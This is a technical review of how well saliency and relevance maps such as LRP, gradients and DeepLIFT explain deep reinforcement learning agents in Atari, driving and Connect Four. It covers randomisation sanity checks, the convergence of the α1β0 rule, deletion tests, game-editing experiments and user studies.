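Several studies confirm that gradient maps tend to be noisy in other settings, but none of them tested LRP. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents to fetch an object in a small grid world, play Breakout and drive a simulated car. In the grid world, plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all gave noticeable scores to irrelevant features. Two perturbation methods, including SARFA, marked only the agent and the object it had to fetch.

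To clean up the gradient maps, Xing and colleagues trained a second network to choose actions with the same probabilities as the first, and penalised it for large gradients wherever the first network's perturbation map had low scores. In the examples they show from all three tasks, the new network's plain gradient maps were much cleaner, and the agents still performed well.

Two networks can therefore play in almost the same way and have very different gradient maps. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so the networks must respond differently to small changes in the frame, even if they choose similar actions in ordinary play. The noise in the first network's maps may have shown real sensitivity that rarely affects its play, rather than an error in the maps. Consistent with this, the retrained agents were more robust to several kinds of adversarial attack.

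Plain gradients sometimes line up with objects. *Carl-Lead* (2021) presents a driving agent whose input is lidar data, which records distances to surrounding surfaces. The paper maps the gradient of the agent's highest Q-value. At a T-junction, the largest gradients fell around nearby vehicles while the car was braking for them. This is one example from one manoeuvre, but lidar input has much less texture than a camera image, so stray gradients may have fewer places to appear.

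Other researchers consider the theoretical arguments enough to choose a method. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use DeepLIFT to train small driving robots in simulation. They prefer it partly because it is less affected by saturation than gradients, and because Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse. DeepLIFT's maps determine which parts of each training image to protect and which to alter, so that the robot learns to cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

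In multi-agent learning, the inputs of interest can be whole agents instead of pixels. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest but do not test using LRP to work out how much each member contributed to a team's result, because the usual Shapley values can take a lot of computation. A team's members are distinct inputs with no neighbouring pixels to blur into, so the sharpness that favours LRP in Atari would matter little. The choice between LRP and sensitivity analysis would depend more on how each handles saturation and negative contributions.

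## Do the maps depend on what the agent has learned?

A heatmap can follow the ball and paddle perfectly without showing anything about the agent's training. An edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines both objects in every frame without using a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of heatmap with edge-detector images of the same photographs and found that some of the heatmaps were strikingly similar to the edge-detector images.

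The risk is higher with Atari frames because they are mostly black. If every pixel of a Breakout frame is multiplied by a random number, the background stays at zero and only the bricks, walls, ball, paddle and digits receive a score. Adebayo and colleagues tested this kind of multiplication and found that the structure of the input dominates the result, especially in sparse images. A map that lines up well with the objects in a frame is therefore only weak evidence that it reflects anything the agent learned.

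### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a parameter randomisation test. The investigator draws a map for the trained network, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and draws the map again for the same image, then repeats this with the next layer down until every layer is random. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. The altered network computes something different, so a map that explains it should look different too. Investigators often compare the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

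The researchers ran the test on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks that recognise digits or clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly did. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later reported in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised, but their own tests confirmed that randomising the last layer left these maps unchanged. This result is awkward for work on agents because Rosynski and colleagues had judged guided backpropagation's maps the clearest in Breakout and Seaquest.

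With gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer looking only at brightness would miss this.

An untrained network can produce maps that show outlines. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the filter positions around it are active. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes near an edge, so the edge shows up on the map even if the filter weights are random.

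### Why α1β0 maps become nearly identical

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the α1β0 rule. Sixt and colleagues did, and they also worked out why it fails. Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in fractions that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For a given frame, the fractions of one layer form a matrix $Z$ with a column for each unit and a row for each input. Passing relevance down through $n$ layers means multiplying by one such matrix after another:

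$$R_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R_{\text{output}}$$

None of these matrices has negative entries. To see the effect of this, suppose every layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B. Unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The table shows the share of relevance on A, depending on where the relevance started.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on A | All relevance starts on B |
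|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the relevance hardly depends on its starting point. Each layer replaces the relevance with a weighted average of the columns of $Z$, and two such averages cannot be further apart than the two most distant columns.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which all columns point in the same direction. The proof requires the matrices to settle towards a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles (as would happen if two units shared no inputs). A rank-one matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^T$, so for any starting relevance $v$

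$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so $v$ can change the scale of the map but not its pattern. With α1β0, conservation also fixes that number, so the map is the pattern $c$ scaled to sum to the Q-value. Maps are usually divided by their brightest pixel, which would make the maps for all four Breakout actions identical.

Gradients also pass through a chain of matrices, but these contain negative numbers. Suppose each layer passes 1 from A to A and 1 from A to B, but −1 from B to A and 1 from B to B. Signals that start at A and B become (1, 1) and (−1, 1) after one layer, and (0, 2) and (−2, 0) after two. They stay at right angles however many such layers follow.

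The pattern $c$ in a rank-one map still depends on the frame and on the weights of the lower layers, which determine what the network detects, so the map is not the same as an edge detector's output. The later layers, which turn those detections into a Q-value, no longer influence the pattern.

### How fast the maps converge in real networks

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close real networks come to it. They placed two random vectors of relevance scores at a late layer, passed both down to an earlier one and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they are proportional. They called this measure cosine similarity convergence and applied it to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 images and five random vectors per image.

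With α1β0, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 in all three. In the small network, the median was above 0.999999. An appendix to *When Explanations Lie* also simulates chains of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The chains converged exponentially fast to a single direction, reaching it to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

The finished maps matched the theory's prediction. For each image, the researchers compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for α1β0 and the other converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Most test photographs contain only one kind of object, which may be why few people had noticed that these maps barely change with the class.

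*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* found the same problem in a network that answers questions about pictures. It compared 1,000 α1β0 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer, and the two sets hardly differed. Asking a different question changed the maps more. A new question changes the network's activations, and therefore the fractions in each $Z$, whereas choosing another answer changes only where the relevance starts. In a game, the equivalent would be a map that changes with a new frame but not with the choice of action.

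### Does the result carry over to a DQN?

The criticism applies to both main studies of agents. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α1β0 in every layer except the first, and Beylier and colleagues did the same for their Atari games. Using the w² rule in the first layer does not avoid the problem, because its fractions are also non-negative.

The 2015 DQN has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, one layer fewer than the small network that Sixt and colleagues tested, so α1β0 probably behaves much the same in it. Still, a DQN's maps may not be completely fixed.

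In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine similarity separately at each location. If two filters at a location have relevances of 3 and 1 in one map and 6 and 2 in another, the similarity there is 1, although the second map is twice as bright. A high similarity therefore does not prove that relevance is spread across the frame in the same way in both maps. The direct comparisons of finished maps do show that it is, but they come from the two larger networks.

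A convolutional layer passes relevance only to nearby units, and each cell of the DQN's last convolutional layer connects to a window of 36 × 36 pixels. The two fully connected layers therefore determine how much relevance each region of the frame receives, and two layers may be too few to remove the influence of the starting point. The lower layers determine where the relevance lands within a region. Because a tunnel is only about four pixels wide, they mostly determine whether the tunnel or the next column of bricks is highlighted.

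Comparing the maps for different actions is also less informative for a DQN than for a classifier. If two Q-values differ by 2%, nearly all of their value is shared, so correct maps for them should look alike. In the earlier example with a tunnel, a ball and a paddle, the α1β0 maps for moving left and moving right were identical up to scale in the last hidden layer, before the weight matrices of the lower layers had been used.

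Few researchers have run the randomisation test on agents. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* ran it only on perturbation maps, for DQNs in four games with 1,000 states per game. Not all of the methods passed easily, as maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer's weights compared with maps from a similar method that covers parts of the frame. The paper mentions in passing that Huber and colleagues tested one modified-propagation method in 2021, most likely their own argmax rule.

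A test on the Breakout agents would be easy to run. One could randomise the output layer of a trained network, then both fully connected layers, and recompute the tunnel's relative relevance each time. If the tunnel stayed bright throughout, its brightness would reflect what the filters detect rather than the value the network assigns to a tunnel. Beylier and colleagues' method allows another check because it draws a separate map for each important hidden unit. If α1β0 had converged by that point, these maps would all look alike.

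### Evidence from training

The relevance maps depend on what the agent has learned, not only on the input frame. On fixed frames, the relevance of the tunnel and the bricks changed during training, whereas an edge detector's output would have stayed the same. The bricks' share of the relevance also depended on the size of the replay memory, which affects only what the agent learns.

These shifts do not refute Sixt and colleagues, because training changes every layer. New filters in the lower layers could produce all of the shifts even if the upper layers had no influence on the map.

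The upper layers do seem to have some influence on the maps. If Lapuschkin and colleagues are right that these layers learned later than the convolutional filters, they probably caused the late rise in the tunnel's relevance.

The other hint comes from the pinball agent, where relevance moved to a new pipe at the top of the screen once a row of icons at the bottom showed four passes. A window of 36 × 36 pixels is probably too small to contain both the icons and the pipe, so the information had to pass through the fully connected layers. If the matrices in those layers had fully converged, the icons could not have changed the pipe's share of the relevance in this way. But the ball and the score had also changed by then, so a fair test would edit only the icons and redraw the map.

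*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such maps often stay nearly the same when the weights are random, and argues that they represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. On that reading, a bright tunnel would mean that the network uses information from the edge of the wall. The size of the tunnel's score would mean little, even though the scores still add up to the Q-value.

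### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can also fail the test because the task is too easy. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in a digit image, so a sensible map for an untrained network might highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the right map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, maps from an untrained network marked both halves, while maps from the trained network marked only the espresso. They did not test LRP.

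Beylier and colleagues' Pong experiment comes close to such a task for agents, because the second ball received a larger share of the relevance in agents that earned points for hitting it. α1β0 maps can therefore reflect a difference in what agents were trained to do, at least when averaged over many frames.

Other objections concern how the test measures similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise helps a map pass. SSIM depends on how two patches vary together, so it is low for patches of unrelated noise, and a method that produced only random dots would get an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success.

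Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. The lower layers are unchanged, so a pixel that has no effect on their output cannot affect the network's output. Strongly active units also tend to remain important. Suppose every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as every unit in another group of the same size. If the weights above them are then drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a given unit is at most about 3%.

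They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to randomisation at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass. Five of the six authors also helped to invent LRP, but their argument about noise is mathematical and anyone can check it. The argument does not fully answer Sixt and colleagues, because α1β0 gives a cat and a dog the same map even when every weight is trained, and random upper layers cannot explain this.

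In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured how much the noise matters. They averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it, and randomised the network from the bottom up. Gradient maps did worse with this smoothing, while maps made with the z⁺ rule, which is equivalent to α1β0 here, barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so noise of this sort explains only about a tenth of the gap.

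They also proposed a version of the test that measures how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random, which avoids comparing pictures. None of the ten methods they tried was best on every task, and they judged all ten poor in absolute terms. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still listed failing sanity checks as the typical fault of modified rules, with guided backpropagation as its example.

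### Rules that avoid the problem

Sixt and colleagues conclude that a method needs negative relevance to avoid convergence. Keeping it usually makes the map noisier.

| Method | Does the map depend on the later layers? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Noise |
| Basic LRP rule, or gradient × input | Yes | Noise, and black pixels score zero |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Needs a reference frame |
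| αβ with α = 5, β = −4 | Partly in VGG-16, less in ResNet-50 | Noise |
| αβ with α = 2, β = −1 | Little | Some noise, without solving the problem |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, α1β0 in convolutional layers | Yes, but mainly in how bright each region is | Fine detail still comes from the lower layers |
| α1β0 throughout, with or without w² or the box rule at the input | Very little | Can give the same map for different outputs |

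DeepLIFT passes because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they propagate back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, its maps converged too. Contrastive LRP subtracts one class's map from another's, which makes the classes look more different, but both maps still come from the same converging chain.

The mixed version in the table would be an easy improvement for an Atari agent. It would use the basic rule in the fully connected layers, to preserve their influence on how relevance is spread over the frame, and α1β0 in the convolutional layers, to limit noise. In VGG-16, maps of this type did change when the weights were random, but mostly by becoming brighter or darker in places.

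The γ rule lies between the two extremes. Raising a low γ improved the maps in the image-removal tests of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, but it also brings the rule closer to α1β0, whose maps depend less on the output they are supposed to explain. The paper also proves a limit on the size of αβ scores that does not depend on the size of the weights, and describes this as a form of robustness. So some of the stability that makes these maps pleasant to look at comes from their weak dependence on the weights.

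Sixt and colleagues did not test Huber and colleagues' argmax rule, under which each unit passes all its relevance to a single input. Any two columns of the rule's matrix are therefore either identical or at right angles. The theorem excludes columns at right angles, so it does not predict gradual convergence in the convolutional layers. But Huber and colleagues use α1β0 in the fully connected layers, where every unit can share inputs with every other and convergence is fastest, so the maps for different actions could already be nearly the same before the argmax rule is applied.

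## Do the highlighted features drive the agent's behaviour?

A saliency map can depend on everything an agent has learned and still mark pixels that make little difference to its play. To test whether the marked pixels matter, some experimenters black out the highest-scoring ones and others edit the game itself, then observe how the agent's behaviour changes. One group compared explanation methods by using each to select what a player could see.

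### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels by their score on the map, removes the top ones, runs the network again and carries on down the ranking. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, measured this by averaging the fall over all $L$ steps:

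$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and the result is averaged over many images. Suppose an output starts at 10. If one map's ranking lowers it to 6, 5 and 5, the falls are 0, 4, 5 and 5, which average 3.5. If another map's ranking lowers it to 9, 8 and 5, the average is 2. Both outputs end at 5, but the first map has the higher average because its ranking puts the important pixels earlier.

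The researchers applied the test to 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours until they had replaced 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. On all three collections, the classifier's score fell fastest when LRP set the order. Sensitivity analysis came last, behind deconvolution, an older method. On one collection it did worse than removing patches in random order. The classifier had learned from a different collection, and the researchers suspect that its derivatives are unreliable for images unlike those it trained on. Samek and colleagues later summarised this experiment alongside their picture of a scooter.

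The researchers also measured how simple the maps were by saving them as JPEGs, since a sparse image compresses better than a noisy one. The LRP maps averaged 13–14 kilobytes and the sensitivity maps 22–25, although file size reflects noise as well as sparsity. The Breakout comparison has no such measurement.

All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour it, because nothing in the test relies on conservation. That is fair, but the test does favour methods that predict the effect of large changes. A gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, so a gradient map can be perfectly accurate and still score badly. The test also used the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1, and the ε rule, which did slightly better. These differ from the LRP rules used on Atari agents.

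### Deletion on a Breakout agent

In the master's thesis *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) ran a deletion test on two agents playing Breakout. Both used the 2015 network design and were trained with double DQN, a variant of the usual learning algorithm. One averaged about 380 points and the other 38, because only the stronger agent received a signal during training that losing a ball ended the episode.

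At every time step, the program computed an explanation map for the best action's Q-value, turned the highest-scoring pixels black and let the agent choose its move from the altered frames. The agent played one full game at each deletion level between 0 and 10% of the pixels. Helmboldt then recorded the level at which the game score first fell below 5% of normal. For the stronger agent, a score that low is hardly better than random play.

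The thesis compares eight methods, including the perturbation methods RISE and LIME. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the frame and gives higher scores to pixels that were visible when the Q-value was high. LIME divides the frame into patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results. Helmboldt tried two ways of drawing the patches.

| Method | Deletion needed, stronger agent | Deletion needed, weaker agent |
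|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| RISE | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| LIME, Quickshift patches | 1.4% | Not reached |
| Plain gradient | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 2.7% | Not reached |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb patches | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

LRP clearly came first, as the stronger agent's score collapsed at 0.5% and never recovered at higher levels. The order of the other methods is less certain, because the criterion counts the first dip even if the score then recovers. With plain gradients, the stronger agent's score moved above and below the threshold until 4% and still rose above it a few times between 6% and 8%. With Guided Grad-CAM, which in this thesis multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a plain gradient map, the score crossed the threshold later but then almost always stayed below it. One game per level is also very little data, and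 the weaker agent sometimes scored twice its normal total with pixels missing.

LRP did better in this test because it highlighted the ball more consistently. When 0.5% of the screen was blackened, about 35 of the 7,056 positions, the LRP ranking covered the whole ball in every frame, along with a few pixels of the paddle. The gradient maps also marked the ball, but not in every frame, so with 1.5% blackened the ball was hidden in some frames and visible in others.

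No agent can play Breakout without seeing the ball, so a short program that located the ball without using the network would probably do about as well as LRP in this test. The result therefore shows that LRP marks the ball precisely, but it is weaker evidence that the map reflects how this particular network works. The test also favours maps that rank small objects first. If an agent depended equally on the ball and on a row of bricks, a map that ranked the bricks first would need many more deletions to stop the agent playing than one that ranked the ball first.

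Blackening a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so this kind of deletion cannot show whether an agent uses the tunnel. Testing that requires putting the bricks back. SmoothGrad did poorly for the same reason. Its highest scores lay mostly in the empty area below the wall, so the frame often looked unchanged even after 9.9% deletion. Helmboldt suspects that the noise SmoothGrad adds there creates spots that the network responds to. Gradient maps that peak just beside the ball are also at a disadvantage, because they waste deletions on the background.

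**The version of LRP.** Helmboldt used the ε rule with a tiny ε and, in the first layer, replaced every pixel value with 1 so that black pixels could receive relevance. In a ReLU network, this ε rule gives a first-layer unit $j$ a relevance of roughly its output $a_j$ times the derivative of the Q-value with respect to that output. The score of pixel $i$ is then about

$$R_i \approx \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}}\; a_j\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_j}$$

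The gradient for the same pixel is the sum of $w_{ij}\,\partial Q/\partial a_j$ over the active units. Before the four frames are merged, this gradient and the relevance differ only in the factor $a_j / \sum_{i'} w_{i'j}$, which gives more weight to strongly active units and to units whose weights nearly cancel. This fits the idea that barely active units cause much of the scatter in gradient maps. However, it means the thesis did not test the combination of w² and α1β0 that showed the tunnel.

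Nearly all the pixels that RISE and LIME ranked highest were bricks. The stronger agent failed once 1.4% of the pixels were removed, even though the ball and the paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use the bricks as reference points, recommends using LRP together with RISE, and warns against assuming that an agent needs what a human player needs. The recolouring test of Beylier and colleagues also suggests that DQNs depend on the bricks. But removing the pixels leaves a strange hole in the wall that the agent has probably never seen, and that alone might explain the failure.

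### Adding pixels back

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reverses the deletion test, partly because deletion is so similar to how perturbation maps are made. It starts with a frame in which every pixel is black or random and restores 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those that have the highest scores. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should rise quickly. The benchmark covers only five perturbation methods, so it cannot rank LRP against gradients, but it shows how much a result can depend on the design of the test.

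The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings to give each method a fair chance, but no method did well on every version of the test. Maps made by covering parts of the frame with black patches did very well when the test also used black, and very poorly when it used random pixels. With grey patches the pattern reversed, and the results on the black test fell to about the level of random maps. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods on the version that used random surroundings and measured the advantage of the chosen action. Other perturbations improved some of those results.

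In Breakout, LIME did best on most versions. In Helmboldt's thesis, each way of drawing the patches did well for only one of the two agents. The benchmark measured the network's output on single frames, while the thesis measured the score over a whole game, so the two results do not strictly conflict. The benchmark's best version of LIME also drew patches in a third way, which Helmboldt did not try.

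In the benchmark, the agents sometimes gave a frame of pure black or noise a higher value than the real frame. When this happens, the output must fall overall as the real frame is restored, whichever map determines the order.

### Frames the agent has never seen

Training shapes a network's output only for the kinds of frame it includes. If an experimenter blacks out half a paddle and the Q-value falls, the paddle may have mattered, or the frame may only have been unlike those in training.

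*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) gives an example from image classification. Some methods search directly for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier's answer at "bird" when all the other pixels are random. These methods score extremely well on deletion tests. But for one photograph, the pixels they chose formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the original picture. The methods had found a shape that triggered the classifier rather than the part of the photograph that had led to its answer.

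The problem affects the maps as well as the tests. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that someone can replace a network with one that gives the same answers on all realistic inputs but behaves differently elsewhere. Researchers have used such replacements to change both gradient and LRP maps almost at will and hide a network's biases.

Recent work on a medical classifier measured how much the choice of replacement matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM but neither LRP nor plain gradients, on a transformer that looks for tumours in breast scans. They removed patches in four ways and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better:

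| How the patches were removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark value, outside the normal range | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Very bright value, outside the normal range | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Patch hidden inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With the very dark value, the confidence collapsed whatever order the patches were hidden in, and the two best methods were barely distinguishable from chance. Hiding patches inside the network separated these methods clearly from chance. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, which is true of the lower-ranked methods, but the same two methods ranked highest each time, and the differences between them were small.

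Transformers process an image as separate patches, so hiding a patch inside the network only requires the attention calculation to skip it. A DQN's convolutional layers can't skip patches this way. However, Breakout's background is normally black, so blackening the whole ball produces a fairly ordinary frame, like one from just after the agent loses a ball. The input looks much less natural when the ball vanishes from only two of the four frames, or when only part of a brick is blackened.

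### Editing the game

Experimenters can avoid unnatural frames by changing the state of the game and having the game render the new frame. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* does this with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects or alter the score. The paper examines the explanations people base on heatmaps more than the heatmaps themselves.

All 46 claims in the paper's survey treated bright areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional experimental evidence, and none of the 21 claims that used gradient maps did. Some could not be tested even in principle, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The paper recommends stating what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow,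 so that an experiment can prove the explanation wrong.

The researchers then tested three explanations of this form on agents trained with A2C. They used gradient maps, perturbation maps and object maps, which are made by hiding whole objects.

In Breakout, a bright spot in the saliency map over a gap in the wall suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the researchers slid the pattern of bricks sideways. If the explanation were right, the brightness should have moved with the gap, but it faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern of brightness. The researchers conclude that brightness at the tunnel depends heavily on where the tunnel is.

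This shows that the agent doesn't respond the same way to every tunnel, but it may still have a narrower skill, such as using a tunnel in the one place where it usually digs. That skill would be enough to explain the finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who counted only gaps in the two outermost columns. The experiment also tracked the brightness of the map, not where the agent sent the ball.

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways. They fixed it at one number, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or changed it to random numbers every few steps. They ran each version 50 times.

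All four changes reduced the agent's reward, some much more than others, yet the brightness of the display hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.29 for any kind of map, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. All but one of the object-map correlations are described as insignificant in the paper's text, but all but one are significant in its table. The researchers conclude that the maps don't determine how the agent will behave.

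The maps correctly highlighted the score display, since altering it harmed the agent's play. But they did not show how the agent used the display, so they could not show which alterations would harm its play most.

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent link between brightness and distance. In the perturbation maps, nearer enemies did tend to be brighter, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. For the gradient maps, the reported slope, correlation and p-value from this second test are all exactly zero for every enemy. An ordinary regression can't produce that combination, so the scores may not have varied at all.

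None of these experiments used LRP, and the survey did not look for papers that did, so the study gives no direct evidence about relevance maps. But its warning about untested explanations applies equally to them, because the explanations of the tunnel and the pinball agent were produced in the same way.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* objects to this approach because, when an explanation fails, nobody knows whether the map was wrong or the person misread it. In the Breakout case, the test's assumption that the agent has learned the general idea of a tunnel may also be wrong. An agent that has learned to use only one tunnel should respond differently when the tunnel moves, and a faithful map should change. Finding out whether this happened would require recording the agent's moves along with the maps. The same kind of edit could also distinguish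 the two toy networks that had identical maps even though the tunnel affected the Q-value in only one of them.

### A Connect Four tournament

Wäldchen and colleagues found another way around unnatural inputs, which was to train an agent that is used to missing information. (Stephan Wäldchen had also worked on the 2019 Breakout study. Felix Huber is not the Tobias Huber of the Atari benchmark.)

The researchers used Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to get four in a line. The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, one for each player's pieces and one for the empty spaces. This let the researchers hide a piece's colour while still showing that its space was taken, so the agent could always make a legal move. During training, they hid the colours of up to half the pieces at random.

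The agent trained with some colours hidden won 66% of its games against a program that simulates 1,000 games before each move, while an agent trained on full boards won 93.6%. But it played better the more colours it could see, and the tournament between explanation methods depends on that. For each move, an explanation method is given the full board and scores each piece by its relevance to the move the agent would make. The agent then receives the colours of only the highest-scoring half of the pieces and chooses its actual move. The opponent is the same agent with a different explanation method. The better a method is at picking out useful pieces, the more games its side should win.

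Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. The results fell into groups:

| Place | Methods |
|---|---|
| Best, about equal | DeepShap, guided backpropagation, Frank-Wolfe |
| Middle | Plain gradient, LRP with the ε rule, deep Taylor decomposition |
| Worst | SmoothGrad |

DeepShap is a relative of DeepLIFT. The Frank-Wolfe method searches for a small set of pieces that keeps the agent's output unchanged, so it optimises for nearly the same thing as the tournament. The framework of deep Taylor decomposition leads to the α1β0 rule.

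LRP had no clear advantage over the plain gradient here, unlike in the results for photographs and for Breakout. For the ε rule, this is mostly because its scores in a ReLU network are close to gradient × input. Every visible piece has the value 1 in one colour grid and 0 in the other, so multiplying by the input does little more than remove the gradient for the colour the piece does not have. The features that separate the two methods in Breakout are also missing here. The researchers ignored scores on empty spaces, so a map was not penalised for blurring into the background.

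The agreement between deep Taylor decomposition and the gradient is harder to explain. Deep Taylor decomposition ignores negative contributions, which may have offset some of what it gained in stability, because in Connect Four the opponent's pieces are often the reason for a move. The researchers did not test this explanation.

They also ran a test with a known answer. In 500 positions where the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, they checked whether each method's three highest-scoring pieces were the three that the move would complete into a line. Plain gradients and LRP both did much better than sampled Shapley values, which have firmer theoretical foundations. The researchers think the Shapley values suffered because the agent's output became almost random when it could see very few colours. So training an agent on incomplete boards doesn't guarantee sensible output on all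 such boards.

Guided backpropagation did well in both tests, although randomisation tests show that its maps barely depend on a network's last layers. A method does well in the tournament if it finds pieces that help the agent play, and a row of three pieces is useful however the last layers process it. A method can therefore win games without explaining why the network chose one move over another.

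### Do the maps help people?

Even a faithful relevance map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. In 2021, Tobias Huber and colleagues combined relevance maps with strategy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour in a few selected situations. They meant the summaries to convey the agent's overall strategy and the maps to explain individual decisions. They studied people's understanding of the agent, their trust in it and their satisfaction with the explanation.

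*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites the study as evidence that heatmaps are lacking as explanations of single decisions, and replaces them with reward decomposition, which divides the expected reward by its source. An earlier user study had found that reward decomposition helped people understand an agent. Huber's own group writes in the Atari benchmark that simply showing heatmaps to users may not be suitable as a final explanation, but still sees a use for them as components of more elaborate explanations.

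The study tested a single LRP-type method, so it does not show whether gradient maps would have done better or worse. It also cannot show how faithful the relevance maps were. As Wäldchen and colleagues point out, a test with people cannot distinguish a poor explanation method from a good one applied to a network that reasons in an unfamiliar way. If a Breakout agent depends on bricks in the upper right corner, a map that accurately shows this may well confuse a viewer more than a misleading map that marks only the ball.
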